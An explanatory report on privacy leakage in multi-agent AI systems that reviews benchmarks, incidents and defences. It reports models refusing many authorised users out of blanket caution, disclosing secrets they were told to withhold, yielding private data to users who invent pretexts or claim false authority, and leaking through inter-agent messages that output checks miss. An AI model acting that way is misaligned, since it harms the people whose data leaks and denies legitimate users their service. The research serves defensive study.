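The shared context in the company with four agents contains the engineer's diagnosis but no note that only the engineer and the personnel office may see it, so the supplier agent's model has to infer this from the text. In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute call the resulting leaks "context leakage" and give two causes. Developers train models to talk with a single user, so a model has no reliable record of which information belongs to whom. Agents also hand work to one another in free text, which can carry details that the sender should have removed.

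### Training with one user

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents the training argument in more detail. After a model learns from large amounts of ordinary text, developers train it on example conversations in which every message has a role. One role is for the developer's standing instructions, one for the user and one for the model's replies. If several people share an assistant, the software has to put all their messages under the single user role and add their names as text, as in "Anna: What does Ben earn?"

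In a later stage, developers train the model to write replies that people prefer. A second model, the reward model, gives each reply a score r(x, y), where x is the conversation and y the reply. To train the reward model, developers maximise the average value of

log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the reply that a human judge preferred, y⁻ is the one the judge rejected, and σ converts the difference between their scores into a probability. The reward model gives each reply one score, however many people the reply affects. A letter that explains the engineer's absence in detail might please the supplier and harm the engineer, but the one score has to cover both effects.

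This explains why models have had little practice with several users, but not why they couldn't learn. The users' names are part of x, so a reward model could learn to give a low score to a reply that tells Anna what Ben earns, if the judges rejected such replies. Ordinary text also includes many novels and email threads in which different people know different things. Only experiments can show how much single-user training contributes to leaks.

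Free-text handoffs make leaks more likely because the receiving agent can't tell what the sender meant to pass on. Suppose the personnel agent writes, "He can install the machine from 14 May, once he has recovered from his heart attack." The legal agent can't tell whether the reason belongs there. If the system accepted only a form with a date field, the personnel agent would have nowhere to put the diagnosis. Reid and colleagues expect such forms to reduce leakage without eliminating it, since a field that accepts whole sentences can still hold a diagnosis. They cite no experiment comparing forms with free text, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

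### Where the 40% figure comes from

As evidence, Reid and colleagues cite a leakage rate of roughly 40% when models summarise meetings, even with explicit privacy instructions. The figure comes from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, October 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 write 20 meeting transcripts. In each, three people discuss a secret about a fourth, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and agree that he must not find out. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The fourth person and one other then join the meeting, and nobody mentions the secret or the information for everyone again.

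The researchers asked each model to summarise the meeting for everyone who attended and to preserve privacy. GPT-4 revealed the secret in 39% of its summaries and ChatGPT in 57%. Over ten runs per transcript, GPT-4 revealed the secret at least once for 80% of the transcripts. The researchers searched for exact wording, so they would have missed paraphrases.

The set-up resembles a shared context, because one text holds information that some of its readers are not allowed to have. But it used a single assistant, only 20 invented meetings and models that are now more than three years old, so 40% is not a good estimate for current systems.

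Mireshghallah and colleagues suspected that the models failed to infer that "all attendees" included the subject of the secret. When GPT-4 wrote a list of tasks for that person by name, it revealed the secret in only 29% of cases. But naming the reader may not have improved GPT-4's judgement, since the lists also left out the deadline or other public information 76% of the time, compared with 10% for the summaries.

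### The same requests from one speaker

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models, several of them from 2026, on 216 scenarios in which an assistant guards restricted information, such as a salary database. Its instructions list the authorised users and tell it to refuse everyone else. Simulated users then ask for the information over up to ten rounds. In some versions they also falsely claim authority, apply pressure or play a role, so the results cover attacks as well as ordinary requests.

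For four of the models, the researchers repeated the scenarios with only one person speaking. If having several users confuses a model, it should leak less in this version. Each cell in the table gives the figure for several speakers, then the figure for one. The last column is the rate of authorised requests served minus the leak rate, a rough measure of how well the model distinguished authorised from unauthorised requests.

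| Model | Leaks to unauthorised users | Authorised requests served | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.7% → 10.4% | 97.4% → 100.0% | 75.7 → 89.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% → 31.9% | 60.3% → 99.5% | 60.3 → 67.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.8% → 6.0% | 55.1% → 63.4% | 53.3 → 57.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.1% → 11.5% | 89.6% → 98.8% | 86.5 → 87.3 |

Of the four models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less with one speaker than with several. Yang and colleagues suggest that the presence of legitimate users helped the other three keep following the access policy. But those models also served fewer legitimate requests when several people were present. GPT-5.2 refused about 40% of the people it should have helped in the group setting, while with a single user it helped nearly everyone, including many it should have refused. Its perfect privacy score in the group seems to come more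 from general caution than from telling authorized users apart from unauthorized ones.

The last column gives more support to the single-user explanation, because all four models did better with one speaker. But the gain is large only for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and for Qwen3-30B it is too small to mean much. All four models still leaked with one speaker, so the number of speakers can't be the whole cause.

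The same four models had much more trouble with several speakers when scheduling a meeting. Their success rates were 15 to 32 percentage points higher when one organiser answered for everybody than when each participant answered separately. The task involved no secrets, but it requires a model to remember which facts belong to whom. Part of the gain may come simply from having only one person to ask.

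Labeling speakers more clearly did not help much. Yang and colleagues marked them in three ways, including explicit tags around each person's words, and privacy scores were about the same for all three. They recommend giving every user a separate role in the message format itself, but none of the model interfaces they tested offered this, so nobody yet knows whether it would work better.

### Longer conversations

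Only some models become substantially worse at withholding information over long interactions, although Reid and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that models in general do. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell from 98.6% in the first reply to 77.8% in the last, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 99.4% to 92.6%. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by less than one percentage point, and GPT-5.2's did not fall. The newer Claude Sonnet 5's score still fell from 99.7% to 91.1% over ten rounds.

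These declines do not isolate the effect of length, because the unauthorised users kept asking, and each request gave the model another chance to leak. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) examines longer conversations in which nobody is trying to extract anything. It builds on CIMemories, a benchmark of stored facts about ten invented users, with an average of 147 facts each. Two agents, each with one person's facts, discuss a task such as a problem with a landlord. In this example, the sender opens the conversation and the receiver plays the landlord. Pairing the ten people with one another across 49 tasks gives 10 × 9 × 49 = 4,410 combinations.

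Sharma and colleagues measured the share of inappropriate facts that the sender stated in full. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, this share rose from about 1.6% in one-turn conversations to 4.9% in six-turn conversations, which is the source of the paper's headline finding that leakage rises up to threefold. The share did not rise for Qwen3-8B-Thinking, and for Llama 3.1 8B it rose by a factor of about 1.4 from a lower starting point.

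Most of the leakage came early, with nearly every model's rate peaking in the first or second turn and then declining. A longer conversation therefore revealed more in total but less per turn. Average leakage stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% whichever of five models received the messages. Without an attacker, then, leakage depends far more on which model writes the messages than on which one reads them.

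### Leaks when there is only one user

Models can leak a lot even with a single user, which suggests that having several users is not the main problem. CIMemories tests models with one user and counts it as a violation if, for instance, a model mentions medical history in a loan application. Leading 2025 models disclosed up to 69% of the facts they should have withheld. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* points out that the model receives the memories as a flat list and has to infer which are relevant.

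The 69% is far higher than the rates in *Loose Lips*, which uses the same invented people, but the two studies count leaks differently. *Loose Lips* averages over conversations and counts only facts that a model states in full. A fact that leaks in one conversation out of fifty barely affects such an average, but it raises the share of facts that have leaked at least once.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, is a workplace version of this test. In each of its 125 tasks, an agent gathers material from simulated emails, chats and meetings, then writes to someone on its user's behalf. The recipient may be a superior, a subordinate, a colleague, someone in another part of the organisation or an outsider. Each task normally includes four facts the recipient needs and four the recipient must not have.

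The nine models, all from 2024 and 2025, disclosed at least one forbidden fact in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it conveyed only 53% of the necessary facts. GPT-5 conveyed 93% and disclosed something forbidden in 27.8% of tasks.

GPT-5 disclosed a forbidden fact in 36% of messages to superiors, 24% of messages to subordinates and 17% of messages to outsiders. Models therefore take some account of who will read a text, but the distinctions they make are coarse. One model revealed its side's walk-away price during a negotiation. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026), which reports on the study, describes an agent renewing a software contract that told the vendor about its company's bargaining tactics, its contingency budget and a planned acquisition that would increase its need for the software. In the company with four agents, the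 finance agent's price limit could reach the supplier in the same way.

Fu and colleagues also varied how much material GPT-5 had to sort through. As the number of facts of each kind rose from one to twelve, the share of sensitive facts that leaked fell, but the share of tasks with at least one leak rose. In a shared context, adding another department's data could therefore make each secret less likely to appear in the letter, but make it more likely that at least one does.

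Ordinary instructions also increased leakage. GPT-5 leaked more when users told it to be thorough, and when they also listed useful sources, the share of tasks with a leak nearly doubled. With these instructions, the agent conveyed slightly less of what the recipient needed.

All these results come from agents with a single user, so the single-user explanation needs to be broader than the one Reid and colleagues give. In an ordinary chat, the reply goes back to the person who supplied the information, so the model seldom has anything to hide from them. A model trained on such chats gets little practice in writing for a third party. This broader explanation would explain both the letter to the vendor and the leaks between users, though none of the studies tests it directly.

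Another possible explanation comes from Eerke Boiten, a professor of cybersecurity at De Montfort University, who told LeadDev that confidentiality is about things that do not happen, while language models extrapolate from things that do. A model can learn from the business letters people have written, but not easily from the facts they left out. This is plausible for the first stage of training, but less so for the later stage, when developers show the model replies that people have rejected.

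Training for helpfulness may also contribute. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used CIMemories to test models after further training for helpfulness and found them worse than before at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones. For example, such a model might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. The number of users had not changed, so what developers reward seems to matter as well as the number of people in the training conversations.

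### Knowing a rule and applying it

A model can leak a secret because it misjudges whether sharing is acceptable or because it loses track of who already knows. It can also get both right and disclose the secret anyway. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested for these failures separately using 270 short stories. In each story, one person confides in a friend, and the friend later meets someone who would benefit from hearing the secret. The researchers asked the model whether sharing the secret would be acceptable and who knew it, and then had the model write what the friend should say.

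| Model | Approved of sharing the secret | Made a mistake about who knew it | Revealed it in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6% | 4% | 22% |
| ChatGPT | 4% | 40% | 93% |
| Mixtral | 4% | 98% | 96% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Llama 2 Chat got the rule wrong. Mixtral got it right but hardly ever identified who knew the secret. ChatGPT also got the rule right and identified the right people in 60% of the stories, yet it revealed the secret in nearly all of them. The last column makes this gap look somewhat larger than it is, because it counts a story if the secret came out in any of ten attempts.

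The researchers then had ChatGPT reason in writing before it replied, and read its reasoning in the cases where it revealed the secret. In 51.2% of these cases, ChatGPT wrote that privacy mattered and then disclosed the secret. In 38.3%, it assumed that the listener already knew it. In 7.5%, it did not mention privacy. In the rest, it told one person's secret while promising to keep the listener's own conversation confidential.

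Newer models show the same gap in *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025), a set of 200 negotiations between three to seven agents. Each agent represents one person and starts with only that person's information, so it can't confuse one user's data with another's. The private facts matter to the negotiation. A public official might want a quick deal because of a project he isn't allowed to mention. In one version, the agents have to judge for themselves which facts are sensitive, while in the other, their instructions name those facts and set penalties for disclosing them.

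| Model | Private facts leaked without explicit instructions | With explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's leakage rate under explicit instructions, but the detailed results show 25.0%. Naming the private facts reduced leakage by 29% for GPT-5 and by between 9% and 18% for the other models. The remaining leakage came from agents that had been told what was private, so not knowing this wasn't the only reason they leaked.

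Some of the remaining leakage was unavoidable. These figures include hints as well as full disclosures, and with explicit instructions GPT-5 disclosed only 5.0% of the private facts in full. An agent that keeps pressing for an early deadline reveals that its principal is in a hurry, but it may have no other way to get that deadline. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about scheduling, where an agent can reveal a private commitment just by explaining why a date won't work. The test was also strict, because a language model checked whether it could infer a particular secret from the conversation, and a hint is easier to spot when the secret is already known.

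Juneja and colleagues found that GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 often gave away much of their private information by the second or third round, while GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick withheld theirs longer. Early disclosure did not lead to quick agreement. When private facts were not marked as private, even GPT-4, the best-performing model, reached a consensus in only 13.5% of negotiations.

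One prompt in *Loose Lips* stressed that the task had to succeed and told the agents to share every necessary fact "without sharing any unnecessary or private information". Leakage rose by 39% compared with having no such prompt. The instruction to complete the task evidently affected the agents more than the instruction not to share private information.

Asking a model to think about the rule helps a little. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5 consider the roles of sender and recipient, and whether each fact was appropriate to share, before it acted. Leaks fell from 27.8% to 22.1% of tasks, but the share of necessary facts that GPT-5 conveyed also fell, from 93.0% to 84.9%.

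Models can also apply a rule too literally. In one of Yang and colleagues' conversations, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised user access to a digital vault. After the user invented a pretext, the model gave out a secret session number that the rule was meant to protect, while still stating that direct access to the vault was forbidden.

### Will better models solve the problem?

*CI-Work* found that agents which conveyed more of the necessary facts also tended to leak more. Wenjie Fu, its lead researcher, told LeadDev that "we cannot just trust the model itself". Sharma and colleagues go further and call the link between capability and leakage a structural feature of current agent systems.

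The evidence for a structural link between capability and leakage is weaker than it seems, because *Loose Lips* defines "capability" as the share of necessary facts that a model passes on. A model that writes more will share more necessary facts and more sensitive ones, and so count as both more capable and leakier. By this measure, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was more capable than Llama 3.1 70B, which has more than seventeen times as many parameters.

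Model size has no consistent effect on leakage. Fu and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4.1 and found that the larger ones conveyed more and leaked more. They suggest that small models overlook sensitive details in long documents, and that large ones put the user's request ahead of unstated social rules. They also note that in CIMemories, by contrast, larger models committed fewer violations. In *Loose Lips*, average leakage was 1.5% for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.9% for the 8B version, but Qwen3-30B leaked less than either of the 4B Qwen models.

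More reasoning has not made much difference either. The "thinking" versions of two Qwen models leaked slightly more than the ordinary versions (4.0% against 3.6% for the 4B model, and 2.2% against 1.8% for the 8B model). GPT-5 leaked slightly less when it reasoned for longer. In the 2023 meeting summaries, GPT-4's leakage was almost unchanged, at 40%, when it reasoned step by step.

Comparisons between older and newer models are more encouraging. The three studies in the table measure leakage differently, so their figures can be compared only within a row.

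| Study | Models | Leakage | Useful information provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juneja and colleagues, secrets not marked | GPT-4 → GPT-5 | 61.4% → 35.1% | Generally higher for GPT-5 |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 21.3% → 27.8% | 87.4% → 93.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Sonnet 5 | 22.7% → 8.9% | 97.5% → 84.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | 7.7% → 2.4% | 61.1% → 74.8% |
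| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.4% → 0.1% | 60.3% → 60.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air → GLM-5.3 | 10.9% → 1.9% | 88.3% → 92.9% |

Leakage rose only in *CI-Work*, by about eight tasks out of 125, which could be chance. The meeting-summary study and *Loose Lips* provide weaker evidence about progress. In the meeting summaries, GPT-4 leaked less than ChatGPT, but the even older InstructGPT leaked least, at 9%, because it left out most of what people needed to know. *Loose Lips* compares different model families, so it can't separate the effect of a model's age from that of its maker's choices.

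A trade-off between usefulness and privacy appears common, but it isn't inevitable. Claude Sonnet 5 became safer partly by refusing more legitimate requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to serve about 40% of them. But the newer Gemini and GLM models leaked less and helped more. GLM-5.3 withheld information from 98% of the people who shouldn't have it and provided it to 93% of those who should.

Yang and colleagues gave every model a written list of authorised users, whereas the agents in *CI-Work* had to infer who was allowed to know what. Models seem to be improving faster at avoiding leaks when they have written rules. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever leaked when it had a list, but Gupta and colleagues found that it still made inappropriate disclosures in *PiSAs*, where it had to judge what each user should see. The company's shared context is more like the second case because it contains twenty sensitive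 values from four departments and no list of who may receive them.

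## Leaks between agents that the final answer does not show

A company might have a clerk read each of the supplier agent's letters before it goes out. If a letter contains only an order number and a new delivery date, the clerk will approve it. But the clerk sees only the letters. The personnel agent may already have passed the engineer's diagnosis to three other agents, and the finance agent may have put the company's price limit into a query to an outside credit-checking service. A server log may hold both the diagnosis and the price limit.

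El Yagoubi and colleagues list seven channels that can carry data in a multi-agent system: the final answer, messages between agents, tool requests, tool results, shared memory, logs, and files that the agents create. Messages and shared memory are internal channels, or paths between agents that the user does not see. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) says people often overlook messages between agents because users do not see them. It adds that when the agents belong to different organisations, each organisation sees only its own side of the exchange.

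Requests to tools are a more immediate risk because, if an outside firm runs the tool, the data leaves the company as soon as the agent sends the request. The leak can happen before the supplier agent starts writing its letter.

### AgentLeak

AgentLeak, a benchmark that El Yagoubi and colleagues published in February 2026, has 1,000 scenarios divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and general corporate work. Each scenario has a set of private fields, typically 29, of which the task typically requires three. Two experts in the relevant profession chose the required fields by rating how necessary each field was. For example, an agent that books a medical appointment may use the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis.

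The researchers ran every scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. After they discarded 21 runs that timed out or left incomplete records, 4,979 pairs of runs remained. The table shows how often at least one forbidden field appeared in each place.

| | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
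| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Final answers leaked less sensitive data with two agents. The paper suggests that dividing the work may have helped, but it also notes that the coordinator had more structured instructions, which could have made its answers shorter.

In 2,076 of the two-agent runs, the final answer was clean but the messages or the memory contained a forbidden field. These were 41.7% of all runs, including runs with no leak. The paper says that output checks miss 41.7% of violations, which understates the problem, because about 60% (41.7 / 68.9) of the runs that leaked had a clean final answer. Checking the messages would have caught nearly all the runs that leaked, since only 0.1% of runs leaked in the final answer alone and none leaked only in memory.

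| Model | Final answer | Messages | Leaking runs with a clean final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 45% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least on both measures, but it had the largest share of leaks that a reader of the final answer would miss. If developers mainly train models to write clean answers, checking those answers could become less useful for finding leaks.

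In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, agents included forbidden data in tool requests in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. Logs contained forbidden data more often, because they also record the agent's reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent forbidden data to tools in 74% of scenarios and left it in logs in 85%. The final answers almost never contained forbidden data.

Half of AgentLeak's scenarios include an attack, but attacks made little difference to how often messages between agents leaked sensitive data. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% of those with a weak one and 66.3% of those with a strong one. Elsewhere, the paper reports that messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of attack-free runs in four popular frameworks. It attributes the gap to attacks, but its own breakdown rules that out. The rate during ordinary work could therefore be closer to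 30% or to 70%, depending on details of the set-up that the paper doesn't isolate.

### What the defences did

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested several defences on selected attack-free tasks that called for more disclosure than usual, so the starting rates differ from those in the main results.

| Defence | Leaks in the final answer | Leaks in internal channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
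| Separate roles for the agents | 22% | 28% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 30% |
| Filter on the output | 1% | 31% |

Like the output filter, Meta's screening tools PromptGuard and Llama Guard check only what enters or leaves the system, so they barely reduced leaks between agents. The privacy instruction went to the agents themselves and cut leaks in their answers by more than half, but they still shared nearly as much sensitive data with each other as before.

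The researchers also built a prototype that removed forbidden fields from messages and memory. Across 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In a separate analysis of 50 scenarios, settings that blocked all sharing of sensitive data reduced task completion to between 35% and 65%. The prototype reduced task completion less because it let through the fields that each task needed. But it used the experts' list of those fields, and a company would have to write its own.

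### How much of this is exposure

AgentLeak counts any unneeded sharing between agents as a leak. By the definitions used so far, most of this is exposure, because no unauthorised person or organisation has received the data. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish a breach of the data minimisation rule, a greater risk of disclosure, and an actual disclosure to somebody unauthorised, and they say that the benchmark mainly measures the first. A hospital whose scheduling agent sends a whole medical record to another of its agents may have broken the law, but the 68.8% figure does not measure the chance that somebody learns a patient's secret. The 27.2% for final answers is closer to that chance, though whether such a leak is an unauthorised disclosure still depends on who reads the answer.

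A single agent can read the same private fields in its own context window, but the benchmark doesn't count that as a leak because no message contains them. Part of the rise from 43.2% with one agent to 68.9% with two therefore comes from the benchmark checking more places for leaks.

All five models date from 2024, which is another difficulty. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, reran 485 of the scenarios with a set of models that included newer ones. In each scenario, they tracked one forbidden value and added agents that had no permission to read it, for a total of four to ten agents, and recorded how often the value reached an added agent. The table gives each model's lowest and highest rates across different ways of connecting the agents.

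| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.3% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.1% | 65.8% |

GPT-5-mini did worse than Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that both studies used, so the problem is not confined to old models. Gemini 3.7 Flash did far better overall, but mainly with data that has a recognisable form. It forwarded identifiers such as account numbers and dates of birth in at most 3.7% of cases, but confidential strategy in 27.6% and criminal records in 63.6%. In the company with four agents, it would probably protect the engineer's bank account number better than the sum the company would accept to settle its dispute.

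Ogundoyin and Ikram arranged seven agents in a hierarchy and ran Qwen3-32B in two frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph. In AutoGen, agents pass messages, so a value travels further only if each agent along the way repeats it. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read, and the results show how much this matters. The recipients are still agents, so this study too measures exposure unless the agents act for different parties.

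| Position of the added agents | AutoGen | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is next to the agent that first read the value | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| All are at least two steps away | 2.8% | 60.3% |

Distance protected the diagnosis in AutoGen but not in LangGraph. The researchers caution that the frameworks also differ in other ways, such as how they schedule agents. Even so, the result is what one would expect from an append-only context, where later agents can read the diagnosis without any agent repeating it.

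The choice of framework mattered even more in a comparison of eight frameworks running the same model on the same scenarios. Forbidden values appeared in 43.4% of recorded events in AutoGen and 0.3% in Google's ADK. AutoGen leaked more than LangGraph by this measure but less in the hierarchy, so a developer can't simply pick the framework with the best score.

### One system with several users

Gupta and colleagues published *PiSAs* in July 2026 and revised it in October. It comes closer than AgentLeak to measuring leaks between people, because each agent in its multi-agent versions acts for a different user. The benchmark gives each item two labels, one for whether it suits the task and one for which users may see it, but the models do not receive these labels.

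The benchmark has 265 scenarios built around nine workplace decisions, such as assigning technical support tickets, discharging a patient or approving a museum loan. Fixed rules determine the right decision, and each task can be solved without revealing anything unsuitable. The users cooperate and nobody attacks the system. Some of the facts an agent needs come with a private detail. For example, an agent scheduling work needs to know that an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the employee has a medical appointment.

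The researchers gave eight models firm instructions to protect privacy and tested them in three arrangements. In the first, a single agent could read everything. In the other two, each user had an agent, and the agents communicated either through a coordinator or directly with one another. Every scenario ran three times, and an item counts as shared if it appeared in any of the three runs. The table gives averages over the eight models.

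| Arrangement | Unsuitable items shared | Hidden items that reached a wrong user | Needed items gathered | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 36.8% | 100% by definition | 96% | 72% |
| Agents with a coordinator | 26.4% | 15% | 70% | 49% |
| Agents in direct contact | 19.0% | 16% | 57% | 53% |

The 100% comes from the benchmark's definition rather than from observation. All the users talk to the same agent, whose context window holds everyone's data, and the benchmark counts this as data reaching the wrong users. A shared context creates the same complete exposure.

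Giving each user a separate agent roughly halved the sharing of unsuitable items when the agents communicated directly. But the proportion of needed items they gathered also fell by about two-fifths. Most of the improvement seems to come from agents sharing less of everything, and only a little from agents choosing better what to share.

| Model | Unsuitable items, single agent | Unsuitable items, direct contact | Wrong user, direct contact | Tasks solved, direct contact |
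|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 47.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 19.7% | 15.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.0% | 24.8% | 17.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.0% | 17.3% | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 10.4% | 11.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 59.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 11.9% | 13.1% | 41.9% |

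No model was best at everything. In direct contact, Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks and exposed the fewest items to the wrong users, so privacy and usefulness can go together. But as a single agent with access to everything, it shared 40.3% of the items that were unsuitable to share.

The rates of exposure to the wrong users depend heavily on two of the nine tasks. When agents communicated directly, Claude Fable 5.1 exposed 54.7% of hidden items when assigning support tickets and 21.4% when scheduling meetings, but at most 4.7% in any other task. All eight models exposed between 54% and 73% in ticket assignment, which suggests that the task or its labels account for much of the rate. Specialists who checked the benchmark's three IT tasks agreed with 80.6% of the labels for who may see an item, so some of the apparent violations are debatable.

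### Memory that moves the leak

With GPT-5.6 Sol and a coordinator, Gupta and colleagues compared four kinds of memory.

| Memory | Messages per run | Unsuitable items shared | Hidden items within a wrong user's reach | Needed items gathered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 16.1% | 11.0% | 58.9% |
| Private to each agent | 12.3 | 13.7% | 10.1% | 54.3% |
| Shared | 5.7 | 12.4% | 34.8% | 66.4% |
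| Private and shared | 6.1 | 11.8% | 36.5% | 65.5% |

Shared memory halved the number of messages and helped the agents find what they needed. It also tripled the share of hidden items that the wrong users could reach, because agents wrote items into the common store that some users weren't supposed to see. An item counts as reachable if the wrong user's agent can read the store it is in, whether or not the agent opens it. The rate of unsuitable items in the messages fell from 15.9% to 12.0%, so someone who audited only the messages would have concluded that shared memory improved privacy.

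### Judgement as the bottleneck

Gupta and colleagues conclude that better system design helps, but that the models' poor judgement limits how much it helps. In every combination of model and arrangement, at least 79.6% of runs failed. This is a harsh standard, since a run failed if it shared even one unsuitable item, exposed one hidden item or missed one needed item.

The kinds of items that leaked are better evidence. Working as a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol shared only 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task. It shared 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but weren't, and 35.7% of the private details attached to a needed fact. The engineer's diagnosis is in the last group because it explains the delivery date.

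In an experiment on ticket assignment, marking a detail as sensitive reduced violations only from 18.0% to 16.5%. Adding a cleaned version of each fact, such as "unavailable from 10 to 11", instead of the warning reduced them to 4.9%. The model could use the right wording when it had it, but often failed to work it out alone. This fits the earlier finding that models leak less when they have written rules than when they must infer who may know what.

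Adding shared memory tripled one kind of exposure without any change of model, so the model's judgement does not fully explain the leaks. Access controls on the underlying data do not guarantee safety either. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) found in *OMNI-LEAK* that attackers could obtain private data from systems with a central coordinating agent despite such controls.

### Incidents in deployed systems

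Several companies' AI products have shown one customer's data to another. In January 2025, the accounting software company Sage took its assistant, Sage Copilot, offline for several hours after a customer reported a problem, according to Futurism. Sage said the assistant had shown "unrelated business information" to a very small number of customers, but denied leaking sensitive data or any invoices.

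A case from China looks more serious. The OECD's *Kimi AI Model Leaks User Resume Data, Causing Privacy Breach in China* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that the Kimi model gave one user another person's résumé during a routine task. The résumé, which proved to be authentic, included a name, a phone number and a work history. Such a leak could come from a mix-up in a database or cache, or from text the model memorised in training.

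Other incidents have known causes that don't involve agents pooling their data. From at least 21 January 2026, a bug led Microsoft 365 Copilot to process confidential emails that their owners had marked as off limits. Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February, but it went largely unnoticed until a news site reported it, according to The Stack. Conversations with Claude appeared in Google's search results in July 2026, but Fortune (2026) found that this affected only conversations that users had shared through a public link. Muse's sharing feature had the same kind of problem, and exploiting it took no hacking skill, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*.

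The "PixelLeak" case is closer to AgentLeak's concerns because the data escaped through files rather than an answer. In *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that AI agents left screenshots containing sensitive company data where anyone could open them. A user who read only the agent's reply would have had no reason to suspect the leak.

No public account of these incidents traces the leak to a context shared by several agents, and there seems to be no well-documented case elsewhere. One possible reason is that systems connecting agents from several departments still seem to be rare, as Reid and colleagues found.

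Such leaks would also be hard to notice. Sage's customer could tell at once that the information belonged to another business, and the keyboard seller in the Associated Press story found out because a stranger came to his door. But a supplier who reads that the engineer has had a heart attack would probably assume that the company had chosen to explain the delay, and the engineer never sees the letter. If the letter reveals the company's top price instead, the supplier has good reason not to mention it.

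Searching the company's outgoing mail might not help either, because a search for an exact figure would miss a rewording such as "Account balance exceeds $50,000". El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted 226 of the leaks they had detected and found that 184, about four-fifths, were rewordings of this kind.

Even after someone notices a leak, they cannot find its cause without a record of everything that was in the model's context window when it wrote the leaked text. Keeping such logs gives the company another copy of the sensitive data to protect, but if it deletes them quickly for privacy, it also loses the evidence.

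## Keeping parties' data apart and stopping leaks

The company can tell its supplier agent to keep the engineer's diagnosis private, and a good model will usually comply. For more reliable protection, the company needs ordinary software that controls what the agent can read or send.

### Why a guarantee has to come from outside the model

Bhattarai and Vu argue that training alone cannot make an agent secure, and that a deterministic program, which always gives the same verdict on the same facts, must check what the agent does. Their main theorem assumes that a model receives trusted instructions and outside documents as one stream of tokens, and that only the model, or another learned filter reading the same stream, tells them apart. Under these assumptions, an attacker can imitate any cue the model relies on, and so can write a document that the model has some chance of treating as an instruction.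 The theorem does not imply that every system will fail or that training is useless.

An agent can leak data by accident, without any forged instruction. A model computes every token from its whole context, so a diagnosis in the window can influence a letter the agent writes. Training can make disclosure unlikely, but no training method makes it impossible in every context the agent might read. If both claims are true, the only way to guarantee that data won't leak is to control what enters the window or what leaves it.

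The formula for the next token never gives a probability of exactly zero, but software can discard unlikely tokens before it draws one. This makes some leaks impossible in a given context, although nobody can check every context. Saying that any leak is possible therefore overstates the premise about training.

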